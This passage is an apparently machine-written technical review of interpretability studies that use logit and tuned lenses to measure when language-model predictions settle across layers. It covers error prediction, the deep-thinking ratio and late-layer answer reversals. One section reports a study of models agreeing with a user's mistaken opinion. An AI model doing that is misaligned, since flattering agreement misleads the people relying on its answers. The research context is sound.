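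Huang and colleagues conclude that confident errors settle strictly in the last 15% of layers, in base and instruction-tuned models alike. The averages don't support "strictly", because many individual answers could have settled before 85% even where the average is 87%. But in the instruction-tuned Qwen, nearly every answer must have settled in the last layer or two, so settling depth barely varies and could hardly separate right answers from wrong ones. Settling depth had an AUROC of 0.50 in that model and 0.61 in the instruction-tuned Mistral, presumably with late settling as the sign of an error. The entropy of the final prediction did better in both, at 0.73 and 0.69.

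Comparing only confident answers could also hide an effect, because most errors caused by a skipped recall step might fall below the 95% threshold.

The paper reports a very large difference in entropy at layer 16, of 2.72 standard deviations, but this compares instruction-tuned models with base models and does not compare right and wrong answers within a model. The instruction-tuned models had more concentrated predictions in the middle layers and made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors. Within Mistral, entropy stayed above 2 nats until about layer 26 for both right and wrong answers. The depth at which entropy collapses might therefore show which of two models was instruction-tuned, but not necessarily which of that model's answers were wrong.

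Probes trained by Huang and colleagues suggest that internal representations can give early warning of an error, although the paper concludes the opposite from the similar paths of right and wrong answers. The probes were linear classifiers trained on the vectors of three versions of Mistral to separate right from wrong confident answers. Their AUROC was already 0.73 to 0.74 at layer 8, long before most answers settled, and 0.75 to 0.78 at layer 16. (The paper gives a sample of 2,000 confident errors for each version, but its other results list fewer than that for two of the three.) The probes might be recognising obscure subjects, about which the model is more often wrong, instead of anything that went wrong in the computation. Either way, the vectors contain information about the risk of an error that settling depth does not show.

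### One wrong sign in a long calculation

Even in a long solution, a single token can make the final answer wrong. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied mathematical solutions in which a model wrote a plus instead of a minus, or the reverse, but otherwise calculated correctly. In one case, Qwen 2.5 72B expanded the determinant of a 4×4 matrix and got every product right, but wrote a minus where the method requires a plus. It answered 323 instead of 83.

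They collected such errors on determinants and integration by parts from five models with 14 to 72 billion parameters, along with correct solutions for comparison. They fed each solution back into the model up to the token before the sign and applied the logit lens there. At every layer, they subtracted the other sign's logit from the written sign's logit. They called a decision late if this difference was largest in the last quarter of the network.

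Depending on the model, 72% to 97% of errors on determinants peaked late, as did 70% to 100% of errors on integration by parts. Correct signs also peaked late, except in Gemma 3 27B, where only 36% did so on determinants. On plain subtraction problems, signs again peaked late in every model but Gemma. A late peak is therefore normal in these models and does not indicate an error.

In 81 of the errors on determinants, the lead peaked before the last quarter of the layers. An early peak does not mean that the sign had settled, so Agarwal and colleagues also looked for the layer from which the written sign stayed ahead of the other sign. Only 26 of the 81 had also settled before the last quarter, or 3.7% of the 703 errors in the analysis.

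All 28 early peaks among Qwen's errors were layer-0 artefacts of the preceding token. In 80% of the held-out determinant cases, that token was `})`, which closes a term in the LaTeX code for a formula. Its embedding alone puts the minus sign 4.87 logits ahead of plus, and the measured lead averaged 4.80 for both right and wrong signs. The lead disappeared in the middle layers, and the signs did not settle until 94 to 99% of the model's depth.

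Between layers 5 and 13, Gemma's readings favored a minus sign if the model had recently written others, especially within the last five characters. Later layers reversed this preference in 17 of the 33 errors with an early peak, but in only 34 of the 109 correct cases.

The full counts show that early settling was more common among the correct signs:

| Model | Wrong signs that peaked and settled early | Right signs that peaked and settled early |
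|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 16 of 116 (14%) | 75 of 169 (44%) |
| Phi-4 14B | 4 of 198 (2%) | 23 of 187 (12%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4 of 150 (3%) | 3 of 206 (1%) |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2 of 102 (2%) | 1 of 175 (1%) |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 of 137 | 0 of 139 |
| All five | 26 of 703 (4%) | 102 of 876 (12%) |

Of the signs that settled early by this count, 80% were right, compared with 53% of the others. Both percentages depend on how many right and wrong cases the researchers collected, so they are not estimates of the models' accuracy. Nearly all of the difference comes from Gemma and Phi.

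The 3.7% figure probably underestimates how many errors settle early, for two reasons. First, the analysis leaves out every case where the written sign led by less than 2 logits at the last layer, which removed 35% of the errors but only 11% of the correct cases. Second, a sign counts as early only if its lead also peaked early, so one that takes the lead halfway through the network and keeps gaining counts as late. In Phi, the median wrong sign was already 4.2 logits ahead at half depth and 11.9 ahead at three quarters. A lasting-match rule applied to every case would probably classify many of these signs as early.

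That rule might not change the comparison in Phi, where the median right sign was also ahead at half depth, by 3.4 logits. The comparison is harder to interpret in Qwen because 159 of its 188 right signs were minuses, compared with 102 of its 206 wrong ones. At half depth, its wrong signs were ahead by 1.9 logits and its right signs were behind by 4.2. This could mean that the errors formed earlier, but if the lens tends to favor plus at that depth, it would produce the same difference even if the model computed right and wrong signs in the same way.

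### Changing the sign in the late layers

To find which layers wrote the sign, Agarwal and colleagues then measured how much each MLP's update added directly to the lead. A few late layers contributed most of it. Two of these, both in Qwen, pushed toward minus even when the model was writing plus. Llama's layer 79 instead strengthened whichever sign the model was about to write, so it must have received information about the choice from earlier layers. At least in Llama, then, a sign can become clear in the lens late even though earlier layers had begun to determine it.

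To test whether these layers controlled the sign, the researchers estimated a direction that represents "minus" in the residual stream. They then subtracted $\alpha$ times the component along this direction, as Li and colleagues did, but from the outputs of the selected MLPs instead of the residual stream. The strongest setting, $\alpha = 3$, reverses the component and doubles its size. On new errors where the model had written a minus, this setting changed the sign in 4% to 93% of cases, depending on the model and the task. The 93% is 13 of 14 Llama errors on integration by parts. A random change of the same size flipped 1 of 923 signs, so general disruption can't explain the result.

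The intervention also broke correct answers. In Llama, it changed 131 of 138 correct minus signs on determinants but none of the 72 correct plus signs. The direction therefore represents "minus" rather than "error". In Mistral Small, the intervention was less precise and also changed 42 of 53 correct plus signs.

Phi responded least to the intervention, although 97% of its determinant errors and all of its integration-by-parts errors peaked late. Only 3 to 4% of its wrong minus signs flipped, counting both old and new cases. About 15 layers contributed to the sign in Phi, and the median lead in its determinant errors was 17.8 logits, which may explain why changing a few layers had so little effect. A lens can thus locate the layers where a prediction becomes strong without showing whether changing those layers would alter the answer.

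In another experiment, Agarwal and colleagues replaced a late vector in a wrong solution with the average of the corresponding vectors from correct solutions. This corrected almost none of the errors. The result doesn't rule out a missing step, because an average over other problems doesn't contain the right sign for the problem at hand. A test of premature convergence would have to supply the information that determines that sign, such as the current term's position in the expansion, before the late layers.

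### Why the results differ

The studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Answers | Lens | Measure | Wrong answers compared with right ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Facts the model knows, including hedges | Tuned lens, full vocabulary | Average probability curve | Appear earlier |
| Jiang and colleagues | The same | Logit lens, full vocabulary | Average probability curve | Appear later |
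| *On the Effect of Uncertainty* | Letters | Tuned lens, answer letters only | Lasting match | Slightly later |
| Huang and colleagues | Confident answers about facts | Logit lens, full vocabulary | Lasting match | Same depth or slightly later |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Plus or minus | Logit lens, two signs only | Peak of the lead, then lasting match | Less often early |

The effect of the lens has been tested most directly, because Jiang and colleagues applied both lenses to the same outputs and got opposite results. But wrong answers do not always appear to settle early under the tuned lens. When the comparison included only the answer letters, they appeared to settle slightly later than right ones. This fits the idea that common words caused at least part of the early readings in Jiang and colleagues' study. None of the four studies has tested this idea by using the tuned lens to read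 the same answers over both the full vocabulary and a short list of candidates.

The result also depends on the measure used. Of the 81 sign errors with an early peak, 55 did not settle until the last quarter of the network. Jiang and colleagues report the depth at which average curves rise but not the depth at which individual outputs settle, so their data might give a different result under the lasting-match rule.

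Models seem to differ more in the size of the effect than in its direction. With the same questions and lens, wrong letters settled later in nearly all combinations of model and test set. In the study of signs, Gemma's answers settled early far more often than those of the other four models, but mainly when they were correct. The early rise of wrong outputs is harder to generalise, because Jiang and colleagues plot curves only for Llama 2 7B Chat. Their classifier worked on three other models, but we cannot tell from its accuracy whether wrong outputs came earlier or later in those models.

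The type of question can change the result even with the same model and lens. Gemma's correct signs peaked late in 36% of cases on determinants and 94% on integration by parts. Whether the model knows the fact matters more for the hypothesis, because a model can skip recalling a fact only if it knows it. Jiang and colleagues chose questions that the model could answer correctly when they were worded differently. Many of Huang and colleagues' confident errors probably concern facts that the model never learned well. On PopQA, the first token of the correct answer had a median rank of 42 in Mistral's errors and 16 in Qwen's, compared with 6 and 5 on TriviaQA.

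These two studies used different lenses, measures and confidence thresholds, so comparing their results can't show whether knowing the fact makes the difference. A further study could test this by asking Huang and colleagues' questions in several wordings, grouping the errors by whether the model ever gives the right answer, and comparing the lasting-match depth between the two groups. If wrong answers settle early because the model skipped a recall step, early settling should occur mainly in the group where the model knows the fact.

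## Long reasoning: whether late-settling tokens go with correct solutions

On short answers, wrong outputs mostly settled at the same depth as right ones or slightly later. In two studies of long written solutions, by contrast, solutions were more often right when more of their tokens settled late. But a long solution has hundreds or thousands of tokens, and few of them belong to the answer. Averages over all the tokens therefore describe the whole text and can't show how early the model settled on its answer.

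### Accuracy and the deep-thinking ratio

Chen and colleagues published the larger study in February 2026 and presented it at ICML, a machine-learning conference, later that year. They measured each solution's deep-thinking ratio (DTR), the share of its tokens that first match the output in roughly the last 15% of layers. They tested eight model variants: GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, each at low, medium and high reasoning levels; a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs; and Qwen3-30B-Thinking. The questions came from GPQA Diamond and three maths competitions: AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025.

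Each model wrote 25 solutions to every question. Chen and colleagues sorted the solutions by DTR into five equal groups and correlated the groups' DTR with their accuracy. AIME has 30 questions a year, so each group there would contain 150 of the 750 solutions. They did the same with several other scores, including reversed length, which is higher for shorter solutions, and self-certainty, which is high when the model's output distributions are far from uniform. The table gives the average correlation over the eight variants.

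| Benchmark | DTR | Self-certainty | Reversed length |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| HMMT 2025 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| All four | 0.687 | 0.605 | 0.594 |

The correlation with DTR was negative in 2 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 3 for each of the other two scores.

A correlation across five points is unstable. If DTR had nothing to do with accuracy, about one in ten such correlations would reach 0.687 by chance. Qwen3's correlation was 0.855 on AIME 2025 but −0.657 on AIME 2024, which has the same format and number of questions. The fact that 30 of the 32 correlations were positive is stronger evidence, but they are not independent because they come from four sets of questions and four trained models. The reasoning level changes only the instructions that GPT-OSS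 receives.

One of the confidence baselines may also contain an error. Perplexity always falls as average log-probability rises, so log-probability and negative perplexity should sort the solutions into the same five groups. Yet for GPT-OSS-20B at the medium level on AIME 2025, the correlation is 0.616 with log-probability and −0.677 with negative perplexity. The groups' average scores would be spaced differently, but that could hardly reverse the sign.

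### Shorter solutions and higher reasoning levels

Chen and colleagues' figures support a weaker claim than their summary for non-specialists, which says that DTR tracks correct answers "far more reliably than output length does". Reversed length had the higher correlation in 12 of the 32 combinations. Its average is lower because of GPT-OSS-120B at the low level, where longer solutions were more often right on three of the four benchmarks. Without that variant, reversed length averages 0.75 and DTR 0.68. Dropping a variant after seeing the results is not a fair way to decide which score is better, but it shows that length was at least as good a guide in most of these models.

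Chen and colleagues object that reversing the sign of length is a post hoc adjustment. But they also cite earlier work that recommends choosing the shortest of several solutions, and they justify their own settling threshold partly by its results on GPQA Diamond, one of the four benchmarks.

Separate correlations can't show whether DTR adds any information beyond length. The paper's example is a pair of GPT-OSS-120B solutions to an AIME 2025 geometry problem. The wrong solution had 27,724 tokens and a DTR of 13.9%, or about 3,850 late-settling tokens. The right one had 3,725 tokens and a DTR of 19.0%, or about 710 late-settling tokens. If late settling measures effort, the wrong solution took over five times as much, even though a smaller share of its tokens settled late.

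The same conflict appears between reasoning levels. Raising GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning level improved its accuracy on AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond but lowered its DTR. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model spreads its computation over more tokens, which increases the ratio's denominator. But the extra tokens lower the ratio only if they settle late less often than the others.

They also warn that DTR may not be comparable between models. In *Do Agents Think Deeper?* (2026), a study of models that plan a series of actions, logit-lens predictions in a thinking version of Qwen3 stabilised at 92 to 98% of the model's depth. If predictions also settled that late by DTR's own measure, most of that model's tokens would count as late, and the ratio would vary less between solutions.

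### Other distances and cut-offs

Chen and colleagues tried two alternatives to the Jensen-Shannon divergence on GPT-OSS-120B at the medium level. With the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the correlation fell from 0.869 to −0.698 on AIME 2025 and from 0.895 to 0.409 on HMMT. With the cosine similarity between the internal vectors, which needs no lens, the correlation was 0.633 on AIME 2025 and 0.172 on HMMT.

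They explain the first result by saying that the Kullback-Leibler divergence becomes artificially small when early predictions are flat, but the formula implies the opposite. GPT-OSS has a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, and a uniform distribution over them is about 17.6 bits away from an output that gives one token all the probability. A more likely cause is that they used the same threshold of 0.5 for every distance. For such an output, the Jensen-Shannon divergence falls to 0.5 bits when the intermediate layer gives that token a probability of about 29%, while the Kullback-Leibler divergence falls to 0.5 bits only at about 71%. A fair comparison would adjust each threshold until all the versions counted the same share of tokens as late. Without that adjustment, it is unclear whether the positive correlation depends on one particular distance or only on a suitable threshold.

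The depth cut-off $\rho$ had less effect, and the relation with accuracy stayed positive at all four values tested. The paper's text contradicts its formula on the effect of lowering $\rho$. This is probably a wording mistake, because soon after, Chen and colleagues describe 0.9 and 0.95 as restrictive, which fits the formula.

### Choosing solutions after 50 tokens

Chen and colleagues also used DTR to save computation. A common way to improve accuracy is to have a model answer a question many times and take the most common answer. Their method, Think@n, starts 48 solutions and measures DTR over the first 50 tokens of each. It then completes only the 24 with the highest values and takes a majority vote among them. The table gives the accuracy in percent, averaged over ten trials, for Think@n, a vote among all 48 solutions, and a vote among 24 solutions chosen by self-certainty over the same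 50 tokens.

| Model and benchmark | All 48 | 24 by self-certainty | 24 by DTR (Think@n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 92.7 | 87.3 | 94.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2024 | 92.7 | 91.3 | 93.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 80.0 | 78.0 | 80.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA Diamond | 73.8 | 76.0 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, AIME 2025 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 90.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, AIME 2024 | 93.3 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
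| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, HMMT 2025 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, GPQA Diamond | 67.8 | 68.2 | 69.7 |

Think@n matched or beat the full vote in all eight cases and generated 48 to 50% fewer tokens. The reduction comes from completing only half the solutions, so any rule that chose 24 of them after 50 tokens would save about as many. Comparing DTR with a vote among 24 randomly chosen solutions would show whether it chooses well, but Chen and colleagues report neither that comparison nor the average accuracy of the solutions they selected. A random half might do almost as well as all 48, because majority votes often gain little from additional samples once there are a few dozen. The largest gain over the full vote is also small, at 3.4 points, or about one question out of 30.

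The baseline for AIME 2025 is uncertain too. GPT-OSS-120B's full vote scores 92.7% in the main comparison but 90.0% in a separate test of how many tokens to read. Both tables give the same number of generated tokens for the vote and the same accuracies for a single solution and for Think@n. Think@n therefore beats the vote by either 2.0 or 4.7 points, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

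In the separate test, Think@n scored 94.7% using 50 tokens and 94.0% using the whole solution. With 100 to 2,000 tokens, it scored 92.0 to 92.7%, no better than the higher of the two baselines. Chen and colleagues then used 50 tokens in all other comparisons. Their AIME 2025 result for GPT-OSS-120B thus comes from the best-scoring of several lengths tried on the same questions.

It is surprising that 50 tokens would be enough. At a ratio of 14 to 19%, as in the two geometry solutions, only 7 to 10 of the 50 tokens would settle late. If tokens settled late independently of each other, chance alone would give the ratio a standard deviation of about 5 points, as large as the difference between those two solutions. Both solutions also begin mostly by restating the problem. Perhaps the way a model sets up a problem already affects whether it will succeed, or the selection adds little to the vote.

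In each of the eight cases, the average token count of the 24 selected solutions was within about 2% of the average for all 48, so Think@n did not work by selecting shorter solutions.

### Entropy collapse in right and wrong solutions

Meng and colleagues found a similar trend with entropy collapse in July 2026. They first compared models before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's correct attempts at problems. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average entropy of the intermediate predictions fell below 2.5 nats by layer 10 of 28. After reinforcement learning, it stayed above 5 nats until between layers 15 and 20. But their full set of plots covers only problems that the trained model solved and the base model did not, so it mixes the effect of training with the effect of getting the answer right. Instruction tuning can have the opposite effect. Huang and colleagues found that instruction-tuned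 models had more concentrated predictions in the middle layers than their base models.

A more relevant test compared solutions by a single base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which wrote 16 for each of the 500 problems in MATH500. Meng and colleagues grouped the 8,000 solutions by the average depth at which their tokens' entropy collapsed. Accuracy rose from 17% in the group with the earliest collapse to 41% in the group with the latest. On DeepMind500, a harder set, the latest-collapse group was about 2.6 times as accurate as the earliest-collapse group.

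For individual solutions, the relation was weak, with an AUROC of about 0.6 and a rank correlation of about 0.15. Meng and colleagues call the signal near chance and attribute its statistical significance to the number of solutions. That number somewhat overstates the evidence, because 16 solutions to the same problem are not independent observations.

### How grouping strengthens a correlation

Accuracy can more than double across the groups even when depth only weakly predicts whether any one solution is correct. For example, five equal groups might have accuracies of 17, 24, 29, 35 and 41%, where the first and last figures are from the study and the middle three are invented. The Pearson correlation between group number and accuracy would be 0.999, because the five points lie almost on a line.

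For the correlation over individual solutions, let $x$ be the group number and let $y$ be 1 for a right solution and 0 for a wrong one. Overall accuracy is 29.2%, so the standard deviation of $y$ is $\sqrt{0.292 \times 0.708} = 0.455$. Then

$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x,y)}{\sigma_x\,\sigma_y} = \frac{0.118}{1.414 \times 0.455} \approx 0.18.$$

The covariance and the spread of $x$ are the same in both calculations, and only the spread of $y$ differs. The five group accuracies have a standard deviation of just 0.084 because averaging has removed the variation within each group, which makes up about 97% of the total. Even in the best group, 59% of the solutions are wrong, and the AUROC of the group number is 0.61.

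The reported rank correlation also fits. For a score without ties and a right-or-wrong outcome, the rank correlation follows from the AUROC, written $A$, and the share of correct solutions, $p$:

$$r_s = (2A - 1)\sqrt{3p(1-p)}.$$

With $A = 0.6$ and $p = 0.292$, this gives 0.16. A perfect score would have a rank correlation of only 0.79, so 0.15 is slightly less weak than it looks, but still weak.

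Chen and colleagues report only the correlation across groups, which averages 0.687. This does not show how informative DTR is about individual solutions. Judging that would require the accuracy of each group or, preferably, an AUROC.

### Depth as a tiebreaker

Meng and colleagues built a sampling method, Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling, that uses the weak signal many times. The program repeatedly picks a random point in a solution, has the model rewrite everything after it, and decides whether to keep the new version. The decision depends on a score,

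$$S(\mathbf{x}) = 4\log p(\mathbf{x}) + 5\,D(\mathbf{x}),$$

where $p(\mathbf{x})$ is the probability that the model gives the solution and $D(\mathbf{x})$ is its average collapse depth as a fraction of the network. The depth term can differ by at most 5 between two versions, so it can outweigh a difference of at most 1.25 nats in log-probability. Its actual influence is usually smaller. If one version's average depth is greater by 0.05, the acceptance ratio rises by about 28%. The program makes up to 160 such decisions per solution.

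The sampler was more accurate with the depth term than without it in all 12 combinations of three models and four benchmarks, by a median of about 4 points. The largest gain was on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, where Qwen2.5-7B rose from 62.2% to 76.9%. Two other samplers that use only probabilities reached 75.6% and 76.1% there, so most of that gain is possible without the depth signal. Meng and colleagues give no measure of variation between runs and claim only that the direction of the change is consistent.

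They also tested depth by itself, choosing the solution with the deepest average collapse out of 16 for each problem. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 63.2% this way, compared with 68.4% when they chose the most probable solution. It is unclear whether 63.2% is better than a random choice, because two appendices give different sampling temperatures, which control how often the model picks less probable tokens. One gives 0.25, at which ordinary sampling scored 69.0%, so choosing by depth would have lowered the score. The other gives 0.7 to 1.0. At 0.8, no depth group in the earlier test scored above 41%, so choosing by depth would have raised the score a lot.

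Leaving out layers 4 and 8 when probing changed none of the reported accuracies, so either few tokens collapse that early or those that do have little influence on which solution the program keeps. When Meng and colleagues probed only the first four layers, accuracy on MATH500 fell to 72.8%, below the 74.8% of the sampler without a depth term. The useful differences are therefore in the second half of the network, between tokens that settle late and tokens that settle very late.

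### Difficulty and length

Neither study's main correlation isolates settling depth from other differences between solutions. The table shows what each comparison holds constant.

| Comparison | Question | Length | Kind of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTR and accuracy | Unclear, probably not | No | No |
| Think@n | Yes | Not by design, but lengths were similar | No |
| Collapse-depth groups | No | No | No |
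| Depth-guided sampling | Yes | No | No |

When a study pools solutions to different questions, depth may only reflect which question the model was answering. Imagine two equally common kinds of question, where a model is right 55% of the time on one and 5% of the time on the other. Collapse is late in 70% of solutions to the easier kind and 30% of solutions to the harder kind, whether or not the solution is right. Accuracy is then 40% among solutions with late collapse and 20% among the rest, and late collapse predicts correctness with an AUROC of 0.62. These figures are close to what Meng and colleagues found, but depth in this example doesn't help choose between two solutions to the same question.

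Their groups pool all the problems. Chen and colleagues write that they sorted the sampled sequences into groups, which suggests that they pooled the problems too, but they may have ranked the solutions to each question separately. Think@n and the sampling method avoid this issue because each chooses among solutions to a single question.

Output length is a demanding baseline for predicting whether a solution is correct. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.93 for length alone on MATH-500, across eight models. Some of this may be because hard questions tend to produce long outputs. Length is less predictive, but still useful, among solutions to the same problem. In *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026), ranking solutions to grade-school maths problems from shortest to longest gave an AUROC of 0.636, compared with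 0.595 for their average confidence. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) found that discarding solutions longer than 12,000 words improved accuracy on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, but much shorter limits reduced it.

A score can also depend on length by accident. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* examines a score defined as the lowest average confidence in any stretch of consecutive tokens. A longer solution has more stretches, so it has more chances of a low value. Among correct MATH500 solutions, this score had a rank correlation of −0.50 with length, compared with −0.08 for average confidence. DTR and collapse depth are also averages, so they should avoid this particular effect. But on the grade-school problems, average confidence also fell with length, with a correlation of −0.50, so averaging does not always remove the dependence on length.

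Two papers show simple ways to control for length. *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) splits the 512 solutions to each question into a shorter and a longer half and applies its selection method to each half separately. The method beat a majority vote by 3.3 to 5.0 points in both halves. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026), which compares how people and models respond to difficult puzzles, uses a regression to relate features of the written reasoning to correctness, with the logarithm of length and a separate term for each question as controls. Replacing those features with DTR would show whether right and wrong solutions to the same question differ in depth when they are the same length.

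### Formulas and prose

Even that regression would not control for differences in content. In a solution that Chen and colleagues plot token by token, words such as "and" and "is" often settle in fairly early layers, while tokens that follow "+" or "=" settle late. The number 13, which is part of the answer, settles earlier after its first appearance. A solution full of new calculations would therefore have a higher DTR than one that discusses the problem in words or repeats earlier results.

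This could account for the whole difference between the two geometry solutions. Suppose 30% of tokens in formulas and 10% of tokens in prose settle late, in right and wrong solutions alike. A solution that is 45% formulas then has a DTR of 19%, and one that is 20% formulas has a DTR of 14%. The wrong geometry solution contains a lot of hesitant discussion and ends with a guess, while the right one ends with a written-out derivation. DTR might therefore be measuring whether the model found a method it could carry out. That would make it useful for choosing solutions, but it would not show that any token missed a necessary computation.

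A fairer measure would compare tokens of the same kind, such as the first digit after each equals sign, and leave out numbers the solution has already stated. Meng and colleagues list numeric tokens among the spans they considered for their score, but they compare right and wrong solutions over the entire completion.

No one seems to have independently replicated the correlation between DTR and accuracy. Yauw and colleagues apply their stricter version of the ratio to three smaller reasoning models but do not compare it with accuracy. They do report that between 1 and 10% of late-settling tokens, depending on the model and the type of problem, also showed a spike in estimated mutual information with the correct answer. Spikes are rare by definition, so a low share is not surprising, but it gives no reason to think that most late-settling tokens bear directly on the answer.

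## Answers that change between layers

A prediction can settle late because no answer leads until the last layers, or because one answer leads for many layers and another then replaces it. Only the second case is a reversal, though the settling depth can be the same in both. Stopping early would avoid an error if the late layers replace a right answer with a wrong one, but would cause an error if they replace a wrong answer with a right one. Researchers have found both kinds of reversal, mostly on tasks they designed to produce them.

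### False examples in the prompt

The best-known reversals from right to wrong come from prompts that contain mislabeled examples. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave 11 models a series of labeled texts, followed by one to classify. Each prompt had one version with the right labels and another with the labels swapped consistently between classes, so that vegetables, for example, were always labeled "sport". The 14 main datasets covered tasks such as judging sentiment, detecting hate speech and sorting news by topic.

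With 40 examples, false labels lowered the accuracy of GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers, by 28 points. In logit-lens readings, accuracy was nearly the same with true and false labels through the early layers, then rose with true labels and fell with false ones. In GPT-J, the two accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. The table gives average accuracies in percent, with standard errors of about 1.5 points, for the output and for a reading taken after layer 16 in GPT-J, layer 30 in GPT-2 XL and layer 32 in GPT-NeoX.

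| Model | False labels, early reading | False labels, output | True labels, early reading | True labels, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 47.7 | 37.4 | 64.0 | 65.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | 44.6 | 42.0 | 53.7 | 54.2 |
| GPT-NeoX | 46.1 | 45.2 | 62.2 | 61.7 |

Only GPT-J shows a large difference. Its accuracy fell by 10.3 points between the early reading at layer 16 and the output, so at least 10% of its answers changed from right to wrong. These make up about one in six of its errors. The true share could be higher, because answers that changed from wrong to right would offset some of the losses.

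Halawi and colleagues traced much of the effect to a few attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block. Removing all of GPT-J's late heads raised accuracy with false labels to 47.6%, while removing its late MLPs left it at 38.0%. They suspected heads that look up earlier texts of the same class and copy their labels. To find them, they scored each head by

$$\mathrm{PM} = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{same class}} a_i \;-\; \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{other classes}} a_i,$$

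where $a_i$ is the attention that the head pays to the label of example $i$ while processing the new text, and $m$ is the number of labels. They called heads of this kind "false induction heads", after the induction heads that continue repeated patterns in text.

The five heads with the highest scores, about 1% of the total, were selected using only a toy dataset. Setting their outputs to zero reduced the accuracy gap between true and false labels by an average of 38.9% across the 14 datasets, with little loss of accuracy when the labels were true. Removing five random heads barely helped. The selected heads also raised the false label's logit by an average of 6.5 more than the correct label's. When only half the labels were false, removing these heads closed only about 15% of the gap.

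Whether the output counts as an error depends on the purpose of the examples. Someone who has deliberately redefined "sport" to mean vegetables would want the model to follow the new meaning. Halawi and colleagues tested whether the models were just learning a new set of names. On one sentiment dataset, they replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" and again gave false examples. Early readings beat chance with the meaningful labels but not with the letters. The early layers were therefore using the words' normal meanings, which the late layers then overrode to follow the prompt.

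The same pattern is sharper in a newer model, Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) applied the logit lens to it and found that the right answer ranked first in nearly 100% of cases at layers 9 to 11, with or without misleading labels. By layer 14, this share had fallen to 0% with misleading labels, but it had also fallen to 49% in the control condition, without them. Patching the five most influential layers, a test that does not rely on a lens, closed 89% of the gap between the conditions, which supports a causal role for those layers.

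*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* also reports late suppression, in models that miscount the characters in a word. It found that the last layer's MLP caused most of this effect, suppressing about 7.5% of the probability mass on the correct answer, compared with about 0.2% for the last layer's attention heads.

But an error that looks like a late override may arise in another way. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) tested whether models that agree with a user's mistaken opinion compute the right answer first and drop it at the end, using 200 pairs of prompts in each of three models. In the largest, Llama 3.1 70B, the average difference between the two kinds of prompt grew until the last layer, with no earlier peak. Individual answers might still have reversed without affecting the average much.

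### Right answers that are readable midway

A model can also get an ordinary factual question wrong after the right answer was readable in earlier layers. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, studied this in 13 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using 500 PopQA questions for each. They counted a failure when the correct answer's first token did not score highest among tokens containing a letter or digit.

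For each failure, they compared the right token with up to eight decoys, which were answers to other questions of the same type, such as other cities for a birthplace question. They called a failure "readable" if the right token's highest score between 40% and 90% of the model's depth exceeded every decoy's highest score. Besides the logit lens and a version of the tuned lens, they used a probe trained to separate right answers from decoys. A control probe was trained the same way, but with a random candidate in place of the right answer. The table gives the ranges for the eight models in the main experiment.

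| Reader | Failures that were readable |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | 23–42% |
| Tuned lens | 33–43% |
| Trained probe | 27–31% |
| All three of the above | 10–16% |
| Control probe | 10–15% |

The right answer would rank above all eight decoys 11% of the time by chance, which is close to the control's result. The trained probe did clearly better than the control in every model. But the three readers often disagreed about which failures were readable, so a study using only one of them would have identified a different set of failures.

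An answer counts as readable if it ranks above the decoys, even if it never ranks first in the whole vocabulary, so these figures are not rates of reversal. For example, the right city could have ranked slightly above eight other cities while a word such as "the" ranked first throughout. Jiang and colleagues' figure of 31% for failed recalls of known facts did require the answer to rank first.

Nor does readability show that the model was close to answering correctly. Ruscio and Thompson tested this by editing the normalised vector at the last layer. Let $u$ be the right token's row of the unembedding, scaled to length 1, and let $T$ be the median of $h \cdot u$ in cases where the model had answered correctly. They replaced $h$ with

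$$h' = h + (T - h \cdot u)\,u.$$

This edit gives the right token as much support as it typically has in a correct answer. In the eight models, it put the right token first in 83 to 92% of failures, while a random change of the same size did so in at most 0.6%. When Ruscio and Thompson matched failures by how far behind the right token was, the edit succeeded 7 to 16 percentage points less often on failures where the right answer was readable with the logit lens. The difference had the same direction in all eight models and was statistically clear in five. This suggests that the readable answers were not nearly ready to output, since that should have made them easier to recover.

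The edit requires knowing the answer in advance, so it can serve as a test but not as a remedy. When Ruscio and Thompson applied it during generation, the model produced the right first token in 83 to 93% of the cases it had originally failed, but a fully correct answer in only 31 to 38%.

Another of their experiments suggests that many of these errors begin before the last layers. For 18 to 45 questions per model, they found one wording that the model answered correctly and another that it did not. They copied the residual stream from the successful run into the failing one at the start of the last quarter of the layers, then ran the remaining layers. This put the right token first in 56 to 89% of the failing runs, while copying a vector from a different question did so in at most 12%. The last quarter of the layers could therefore produce the right token when given a better input. In these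 cases, support for the answer was probably too weak before those layers, rather than strong and then overridden by them.

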